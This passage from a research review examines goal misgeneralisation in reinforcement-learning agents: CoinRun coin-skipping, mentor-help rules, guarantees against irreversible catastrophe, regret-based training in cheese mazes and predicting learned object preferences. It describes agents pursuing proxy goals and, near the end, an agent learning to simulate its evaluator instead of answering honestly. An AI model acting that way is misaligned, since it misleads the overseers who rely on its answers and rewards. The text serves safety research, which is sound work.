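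The mazes are better evidence for a learned goal. Their walls differ from level to level, and a mouse that only moved up or right would soon be stuck in a dead end. To reach the corner of an unfamiliar maze, the mouse has to move away from the corner whenever the path does. The agent adapts its route to a destination, which is most of what people mean by pursuing a goal. But Langosco and colleagues say their results don't show that the network has learned an internal process of optimisation.

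### Two candidate rewards and one answer

If the training levels fit two goals, an agent could work out both and ask which one is right. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. The agent first learned from the ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, without reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with those from the ordinary levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

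A person then looked at an example of success under each candidate reward and picked the correct reward. This is similar to the questions about rewards in the flight-shopping example, but here one answer was enough. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. A "prudent" version received no answer and maximised the average of the two candidate rewards.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
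|---|---|
| Scripted player | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer | 71.70% |

The improvement is modest, and the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement ACE achieved. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. It needs images of the new situation before it can propose candidates, so somebody has to collect them while the agent's goal may still be wrong.

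### Handing control to a mentor

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with PPO on ordinary levels and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with randomly placed coins. The first agent then played 1,000 test levels with misplaced coins, and whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step.

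The agent needs a rule for deciding when to ask. A policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Trinh and colleagues based five rules on these numbers. The agent asks for help if

- the probability of its most likely action is below a threshold,
- the logit of its highest-scoring action is below a threshold,
- the probability of the action it has just drawn is below a threshold,
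- the logit of the action it has just drawn is below a threshold, or
- the entropy of its action probabilities is above a threshold.

Suppose the agent gives "right" a probability of 0.7 and "jump" 0.3, and draws "jump". With a threshold of 0.5, the agent asks for help if the rule uses the probability of the drawn action, but not if it uses the probability of the most likely action.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using ordinary levels. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks for help when its top probability is lower than it was on 80% of the steps in those levels. With a stricter threshold the agent asks less often but gets less help, so they compared the average reward under each rule at every rate of asking. They did not penalise the agent for asking.

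All five rules beat playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after it had already reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to the misplaced coin, which was the only difference from its training levels.

How often the agent asked also suggests that it was no more uncertain overall in the test levels than in the ordinary ones. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, it asked on about 20% of the steps in the test levels, and the rates for the other percentiles matched just as closely. If it had been more uncertain in the test levels, it would have crossed the threshold more often there.

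### Looking for unusual images

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detection method that trains a network to map familiar images to points inside the smallest possible sphere. If a new image's point is farther from the centre than a set threshold, the image counts as unusual and the agent asks for help. One version used the raw image, and the other used the agent's latent features, which are the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network.

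With latent features, this worked better than the five earlier rules, but with raw images it was barely better, possibly because the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background, ground and monsters.

Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five rules based on the agent's actions. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random helps because the agent asks throughout the level, not only at the wall. If the agent has a 10% chance of asking at each step and spends ten steps near the coin, there is a 65% chance that the mentor chooses at least one of those ten actions. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help near the coin. The version of Deep SVDD with latent features also asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between its questions and the appearance of the coin.

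### What the agent's features left out

To see how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels. A designer could not normally do this, so the results show only what is possible. Each rule chose at every step whether the agent or the mentor would act, one using the raw image and the other using the agent's latent features. With either rule, the agent and mentor together scored far higher than all the earlier methods. They also beat the mentor playing alone, which suggests that the agent was the better player in some situations.

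| What the rule saw | Steps with a question, coin visible | Steps with a question, coin not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule that used the image triggered requests for help only when the coin was in view. The rule that used the latent features triggered them mostly near ledges where the character might jump over a coin, whether or not a coin was there. Many of the coins in these levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a rule without information about the coin.

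Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features apparently don't represent the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that recognised the end could get the reward without recognising the coin. In the earlier experiment, the critic's output mostly didn't depend on the coin, which fits this explanation. The evidence is indirect, though, because a rule can ignore information that is present in the features. Langosco and colleagues also found that the coin occasionally affected the critic's output. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to detect the coin from the latent features alone.

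If the explanation is right, the agent is confident as it runs past the coin because its features do not reflect any change, so no threshold on its uncertainty can fix the problem.

### A benchmark for yielding control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same four researchers, introduces a benchmark in which an agent, the "novice", must decide at each step whether to act or let an expert, which is also a program, take control. The novice has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with an expert. The benchmark covers 19 environments: 11 Procgen games, three gridworlds and five tasks with a simulated robot arm.

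Here, each step under the expert's control reduces the novice's reward by α times the expert's average reward per step. If an expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, it averages 0.2 per step, so with α = 0.4 the novice loses 0.08 for each step of help. With α = 1, a novice that leaves every step to the expert ends up with about zero. Danesh and colleagues tested each method at several values of α and combined the results into one score.

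Danesh and colleagues also have to choose the threshold before the novice meets the new environment, which they do by simulation. They train a deliberately weak agent on only a few levels, use the real novice as its expert, and keep the threshold that works best for this pair on the training tasks.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies across 19 environments. Even the most successful methods came first in only three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. A rule trained on the test environment itself performed substantially better than the best method in ten environments. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test made little difference in most of them, but CoinRun was an exception. Existing methods therefore seem to be limited mainly by the simplicity of their rules.

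For rules trained on the test environment, raw observations were more useful than the novice's internal features in 15 of the 19 environments, which extends the finding about the coin to many other tasks. But rules based on the novice's action scores beat Deep SVDD in ten environments, whereas Deep SVDD did slightly better when the coin moved. This may be because the benchmark's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels rather than the position of the coin. An agent may well become unsure of its actions when a level is too hard, but it can have the wrong goal without becoming unsure.

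### A guarantee against catastrophe

Missing a coin does no lasting harm, but a driving agent that crashes can't make up for it by driving well afterwards. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when an agent can learn safely even though some mistakes are irreparable. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ(x, y) of action y is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, provided none has happened before.

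The chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Its regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

Plaut and colleagues want both this total and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as T grows. Learning theory usually requires only that the average regret per round shrink, which would permit a fatal mistake as long as many rounds followed it.

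The agent never observes the payoffs, because nobody sees the probability of a crash, only whether one happened. It learns entirely from the mentor's answers. To carry an answer over to a new situation, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

The action the mentor took in a similar situation x′ is almost as safe in x as the action the mentor would take in x. L sets how fast this guarantee weakens as the distance between x and x′ grows. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.05, reusing the earlier action adds at most 0.005 to the risk. At a distance of 20, the bound is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

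*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity, and the assumption would require one that puts the two spots far apart.

### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalisation alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor for help approaches zero, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

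The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1 and the line of situations has length 1. The wrong action then adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time, or in roughly 450,000 rounds, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

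The agent needs some regularity in the mentor's behaviour, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated on particular points. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can reproduce.

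### How the agent decides when to ask

Their algorithm combines learning about the mentor with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following.
2. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. In other rounds, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and notes which action that policy proposes.
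4. It compares the situation with earlier unfamiliar ones in which the mentor took the same action. If even the nearest is farther away than a set threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent always has to ask a question in a situation unlike all earlier ones, because any action it proposes there fails the test in step 4. It has no easier way to find out what is safe. The answers it already has don't help in a situation so different, and trying an action could cause the harm it is meant to avoid.

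The guarantee comes from multiplying the number of mistakes by the added risk from each. The learning steps limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the threshold, which shrinks as T grows, limits the added risk when it does. If one number describes each situation, the bound on the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/3) and the bound on the added risk from each falls as T^(−2/3), so their product falls as T^(−1/3). For a million rounds, these factors are 100, 1/10,000 and 1/100.

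If n numbers describe each situation, the regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds with a question as T^(−1/(4n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms:

| Numbers per situation | Regret | Share of questions | Extra rounds needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| 2 | T^(−1/5) | T^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as many |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(−1/42) | 4.4 trillion times as many |

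The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but when situations have many dimensions, the theorem allows it to keep asking for an extremely long time. A Procgen image consists of 12,288 numbers, so a guarantee based on raw pixels would have no practical value.

### From avoiding harm to earning reward

An agent could meet this guarantee and achieve nothing useful, because its only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to MDPs where the agent must also earn reward and some actions have permanent effects.

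Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent cannot know which is which until it has tried one, and it cannot undo that choice. Earlier theories often measured an agent's performance in the states it had reached, so an agent that chose the bad action would count as successful from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

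They prove that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero. The proof allows infinitely many states and needs no resets. It also simplifies the rule for asking. The agent can follow any algorithm that learns well when mistakes are harmless, as long as it asks whenever a state is unfamiliar. The share of questions now falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so when each state is described by n = 10 numbers, halving the share takes about 4 million times as many steps instead of 4.4 trillion times as many.

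Both guarantees depend on a measure of distance that reflects what matters for the decision. The agent doesn't have to know L or build the measure, but it must be able to tell how far a new state is from the nearest relevant old one. The CoinRun agent apparently lacked this ability. If its features leave out the coin, two screens that differ only in the coin's position are at distance 0. Local generalisation would then require the mentor's action on one screen to be just as good on the other, but it isn't when the coin is ahead on one and behind on the other. An agent that measures distance with these features will treat the new level as familiar and run past the coin without asking the mentor.

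## Cheese mazes: choosing training levels by regret

An agent that cannot detect when its learned goal has stopped matching its reward will not ask for help at the right moments. Training on levels that expose the wrong goal avoids this problem, and in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough. But Langosco and colleagues knew which object to move. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether a training algorithm could pick out such levels when the wrong goal an agent might learn is not known in advance.

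The main example adapts Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which in training nearly always lies in the top-left corner. Each maze is a 13 × 13 grid in which a cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse sees the whole maze and has up to 128 steps. The discount factor is 0.999, so a short delay reduces the value of the reward only slightly.

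### Levels that separate the two goals

The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible.

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach both places, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there until time runs out, earning 0 instead of nearly 1.

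Walls also affect whether a level is distinguishing. If they seal off the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is. If they seal off only the corner, no policy can achieve the proxy goal, so all policies are equally good at it, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a mouse looking for the corner might still reach the cheese by accident.

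In training, a share α of the levels is C-distinguishing, and this share rises to β in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. It is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1, because pursuing the wrong goal then rarely lowers the reward in training but nearly always does in deployment.

### Average return tolerates a rare failure

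Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, an objective called maximum expected value. As with the rare states described earlier, returns lie between 0 and 1, and any policy whose average return is within ε of the best can count as fully trained. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, and its true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

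The proof constructs a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing. In each distinguishing level, the proof chooses proxy-optimal behaviour that loses more than C. The policy's average loss is therefore at most α in training but more than βC in use.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in training, half the stopping rule's limit. If every level in deployment is distinguishing (β = 1) and C = 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.8 per level. If a perfect mouse earns 0.98, this one earns less than 0.18.

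The theorem shows that training may produce the bad policy, but whether PPO would find it depends on PPO's inductive bias. Raising α just above ε would not remove the problem. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, a mouse could still miss the cheese completely in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, because this would add only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to its expected regret.

### Worst-case regret

Let G(π; Λ) be the regret of a policy π, its shortfall from the best possible return in each level, averaged over a distribution of levels Λ. Minimax expected regret imagines an adversary that answers each policy with the distribution on which its regret is highest, and looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

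minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

By the second theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum is within ε of the best possible return on every distribution of levels, for any α and β.

The proof depends on the mouse seeing the level. Each maze has a best policy, and a mouse that can tell the mazes apart can follow the right one in each. This combined policy has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose, including the levels met in use. The corner-seeking mouse does not meet this condition when ε is 0.02, because the adversary could choose a distribution made up entirely of distinguishing levels, where the mouse's regret exceeds 0.8.

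The two theorems use the same ε but set very different requirements. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by choosing the mouse's worst level. The mouse must therefore come within ε of the best possible return in every maze, whereas ordinary training requires this only on average. A 13 × 13 grid allows more than 10⁵⁰ arrangements of walls, so no algorithm can check them all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

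The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. If the regret it finds is always within η of the highest possible, the bound becomes ε + η. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.05, the mouse may lose up to 0.07. But an adversary that never finds a maze with misplaced cheese misses a regret of more than 0.8, and the bound is then too loose to rule out the corner-seeking mouse.

Minimising regret works better than maximising the worst-case return. If the cheese is walled off, every policy earns 0, so an adversary that selects for low returns will choose that maze, even though the mouse can learn nothing there. The regret in that maze is also 0, so an adversary that selects for high regret discards it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained for the worst-case return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's selection for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes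 with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

### When the mouse cannot see the level

If some mazes hide the cheese behind one of two doors and the mouse has time to open only one, it can do no better than guess. Its regret in these mazes therefore averages at least 0.5, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is also at least 0.5. A mouse that runs to an empty corner half the time in ordinary mazes can still attain that minimum.

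*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning stagnates once the agent reaches this limit, because the adversary then samples only levels in which regret cannot be reduced further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for hidden levels. In this version, the permitted loss grows by the gap between the lowest worst-case regret and the lowest regret achievable on the levels met in use. In the example with the doors, the mouse could lose 0.5 + ε in ordinary mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues, which keeps reducing regret in the remaining levels.

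### Three ways to choose levels

The experiments compare one method that maximises average return with two that approximate the adversary. All three train the same kind of network with PPO and differ only in where the levels come from.

- Domain randomisation draws a new batch of levels from the training distribution in every cycle, lets the agent play them, and updates the policy.
- Prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two cycles out of three, it draws new levels, has the agent play them without learning, estimates the regret, and keeps those with the highest estimates. In the other cycles, it trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with high regret, and updates their estimates.
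- ACCEL does the same but also edits levels. After each training cycle, it makes 12 random changes to each level it has just used, estimates the regret on the results, and stores the best candidates.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits to the cheese mazes could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting position, but could not move the cheese. Every maze with misplaced cheese therefore traced back to one drawn from the training distribution. Once ACCEL has such a maze, it can fill the store with variations on it, while prioritised level replay gets another only when the training distribution produces one.

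### Estimating the best possible return

To calculate regret, an algorithm needs the best possible return in each level, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two estimators. The practical one, "max-latest", takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtracts its current average. "Oracle-latest" computes the best return exactly from the map, so it is a better estimator than designers normally have. In a cheese maze whose shortest path has d steps, the best return is 0.999^(d−1), or about 0.98 for 20 steps.

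If the mouse has reached the cheese only once in 50 attempts at this maze, the practical estimate is about 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, very close to the true regret. If it has never reached the cheese, the estimate is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as for an unsolvable maze.

Other regret estimators have different weaknesses. PAIRED, an early method from 2020, trains a second agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns, as *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) explains. If both agents run to an empty corner, the difference is 0. *TRACED* (2025) describes positive value loss, which averages the amounts by which an episode goes better than the agent's critic predicted. When a mouse expects cheese in an empty corner, the episode goes worse than predicted, and this score counts the shortfall as 0.

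### Results in three environments

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, domain randomisation produced agents that did well in ordinary levels and badly in distinguishing ones. In the distinguishing levels, their proxy returns rose as their true returns fell, which shows that they were still capable. Under the theorem, this failure is possible when α is at most ε, but in two environments it persisted at shares well above 1%, where ignoring the true goal should have noticeably reduced their reward.

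The regret-based methods worked at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced mice that found the cheese when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. The published settings imply that a cheese-maze run at this lowest share drew about 1.6 million new levels, of which about 16 had misplaced cheese. ACCEL had to multiply those few into a useful training set by editing them. Prioritised level replay with the practical estimator was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

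Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tracked which levels the adversaries chose. With one exception, described below, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than these levels occurred in the training distribution, which supports the proposed explanation for the better results.

Regret-based training took about twice as long per run as domain randomisation (80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese mazes), because the agent also plays levels it doesn't learn from. The extra time doesn't explain the difference in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped failing if training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. But when the share was lower, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

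The thresholds depend on the task's design. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input marks the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the dish more tempting. When the input marked each once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Marking the dish more times made domain randomisation much more vulnerable but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

A finer test used 122 levels with the same walls and varied only the position of the cheese. With more advanced algorithms, the mouse found the cheese in more positions, but it still failed in some. The trained policies were therefore not minimax optimal, even where their average scores were good.

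Regret also does not show whether an agent does harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that regret compares an agent with the best outcome, and propose comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed it. In the maze, that baseline is 0, which is also what a mouse earns by sitting in an empty corner, so the experiments produced useless agents but no harmful ones. A guarantee of regret of at most ε would still limit harm if the best policy is at least as good as having no agent, because the agent would then fall at most ε below the baseline.

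### Keys, chests and a biased estimate

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than domain randomisation. This environment is also based on a game from Langosco and colleagues. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues blame inaccurate estimates of regret. An agent that plays partly at random is unlikely to do well in a level with only three chests, so its highest recorded return there underestimates the best possible return. Suppose the best route opens all three chests for a return of almost 3, but the agent has never opened more than one. The true regret is about 2, but the estimate is about 0. In an ordinary level where the agent sometimes opens three chests and sometimes two, the estimate is positive. The algorithm therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards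 the one that would have corrected the agent's goal.

ACCEL's edits then made the problem worse by producing more levels like those it had wrongly kept. The same algorithm succeeded with exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate. But computing exact regret meant trying 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which is feasible only because the levels are small.

### Scores that replace regret

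Much recent work on level selection has moved away from regret. *PACE* (2026) describes a shift towards choosing environments by signals of how much the agent learns from them. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats a finding that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare. A popular alternative is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted it because earlier research found it often outperformed common regret estimates.

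Learnability suits an agent that is gradually acquiring a skill, but it may not suit one with the wrong goal. The table compares scores for levels where the best possible return is 1.

| Success rate | True regret | Practical estimate | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A level where the mouse almost always runs past the cheese ranks as low by learnability as one the mouse has nearly mastered, but near the top by regret. Choosing levels by learnability might still work if the mouse sometimes comes across cheese near its usual route and what it learns there carries over to the rest of the maze. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied learnability in connection with misgeneralised goals.

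However, *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) argues that a level with high regret may teach the agent nothing, for instance because it is far too hard. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) still choose levels by regret but estimate it differently. They found that existing approximations fail to identify difficult levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their own score, maximised negative advantage, did better, especially when they combined it with a generator that gets more frequent feedback while building a level. Their findings bear directly on the failure in Keys and Chests, though they aimed to train more capable agents, not to correct a wrong goal.

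### Producing the decisive levels

The main attraction of regret is that designers can use it without knowing the proxy goal. They still need a way to generate levels in which that goal fails. When α was 0, the ordinary methods had no levels with misplaced cheese to amplify.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL move the cheese to a random place in each edited maze. The store filled with distinguishing levels, and the mouse learned to find the cheese even though the training distribution always put it in the corner. Similar edits worked in the other two environments, with either estimator. They also tried a more restricted version, in which an edit misplaced the cheese only as often as the training distribution did. It did worse than the version that never moved the cheese, because each edit was likely to put misplaced cheese back in the corner.

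The success at α = 0 is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because a designer who can write an edit that moves the cheese has already thought of moving it and could randomise its position from the start. The method would be more valuable if edits could change many things and regret identified which of them mattered, but the experiments did not test this.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches simulated football for situations where TiZero, a trained agent, does much worse than a reference policy. It found these high-regret situations all over the pitch, including one in which TiZero shot into its own goal. Stronger reference policies revealed more regret, so the regret estimate depends on having a reference that plays the situation well.

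Another option is to let a program write the environments. In *SPADE* (2026), an environment designer earns a reward equal to how much better a reasoning agent does with a hint than without one. If the hint always lets the agent do as well as possible, this difference equals the regret. The paper proves that if neither the designer nor the agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent has zero regret in every environment the designer could write. Otherwise, the designer would switch to an environment where the agent has some regret. The proof doesn't show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

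Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or constructing rare failures. But their results suggest that stronger search helps only if the regret estimates improve too. In Keys and Chests, the more flexible adversary did more damage when its estimates were biased.

Even a perfect adversary can choose only from the levels its generator can produce. If none of those levels contains lava, the theorem applies to every distribution of lava-free mazes but not to mazes with lava.

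### Rewards that are wrong in rare levels

The theory also assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these rare cases, as it was for the lava robot.

Regret-based training then reinforces the mistake. In the example with the two routes, the written reward gave lava a weight of 0, so the lava route returned −4 and the detour −8. A robot that took the detour would have a measured regret of 4, so the adversary would keep choosing this map until the robot learned to cross the lava. Domain randomisation would rarely have shown it the map. A designer could check the selected levels for such errors, much as the car designers did with the environments their assistant proposed, but she would catch only the errors visible to her.

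The estimated correlation between the proxy and the true reward may be wrong. As future work, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* suggests training to minimise the worst-case regret over all plausible correlations. This would use techniques such as level replay, with correlations in place of mazes.

The problem is harder when the reward comes from someone who judges the agent's answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent may learn to simulate its evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. The two goals lead to different answers only when the evaluator makes a mistake, and then predicting the evaluator earns more reward. An agent that does this has no measured regret, so the adversary has no reason to select those cases. An honest agent would have regret in them, and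 training on them would make it less honest.

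## Object mazes: predicting the goal an agent will pursue

Langosco and colleagues learned only by testing their maze agent that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In May 2026, Brown and Young studied whether an agent's training history is enough to predict such choices. They also varied the number of training stages, because developers train language models in several stages and little is known about how the early stages affect the finished system.

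### Twenty-four objects

Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid in which each cell has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as a 128 × 128 pixel colour image and has to reach the goal, an object with a colour and a shape. The goal's position is random, so the agent cannot use location to identify it. Some agents trained with a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

Brown and Young trained each agent with PPO for one or two stages of 3 million steps. For example, an agent might learn to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. The training goals were red, blue or black crosses, pluses, diamonds or rings. The test added the colour green and two shapes, circles and hollow diamonds, so half of the 24 test objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

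In each test maze, the agent could reach one of two objects or neither. Every agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of objects. Brown and Young analysed 298 agents in all, starting with 108. Together, the 298 agents played about 8.2 million test episodes.

### Are the preferences coherent?

An agent might prefer red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to green circles, and green circles to red crosses. No ranking of the objects could describe these preferences, so it would make little sense to ask what the agent's goal was. Brown and Young therefore checked whether a single score per object could explain each agent's choices.

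They used Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points gives A a 76% chance, and 400 points gives it 91%. Reaching neither object counts as another competitor with a score of 0, so a negative score means the agent is more likely to reach nothing than to reach that object.

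For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs where the agent's preference was at least 10 percentage points. Across all held-out pairs, the predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

The agents' preferences were thus fairly consistent, even among objects they had never seen. This consistency is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the CoinRun agent's run to the right, because the positions of the objects and walls changed from maze to maze, so no fixed direction of travel would produce a stable ranking of the objects. It does not show that the network stores such a ranking.

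### What the agents preferred

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour, probably because the maze walls are black too.

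Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the agents' convolutional networks, because earlier research found that such networks tend to classify images by shape. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, however, the agents preferred colour, so a designer can't assume that agents will always prefer shape.

Training an agent on one feature could also change how much it valued another, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion. In their fitted model, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, even though no agent trained on circles, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

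The two-stage agents showed how earlier training carries over:

- Values from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
- If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened its value and suppressed the new one. An agent that had already learned to reach one red object, and then trained on a red cross, valued red more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
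- Reversing the stages changed the result when the goals shared a feature. When they shared none, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

The suppression makes sense if the agent learns only as much as it needs to. An agent that already heads for anything red will reach most red crosses, so it gains little in the second stage from learning about their shape. Some agents' rewards did not drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. In a similar effect that psychologists call blocking, an animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light later added to the tone.

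### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network with ten latent variables and simulates how reward would change them.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten features, four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 for everything else.
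2. Give the object the value v = φ·(Sw). Here w is the list of latent variables, which all start at the same number w₀. The saliency matrix S determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and which features it confuses.
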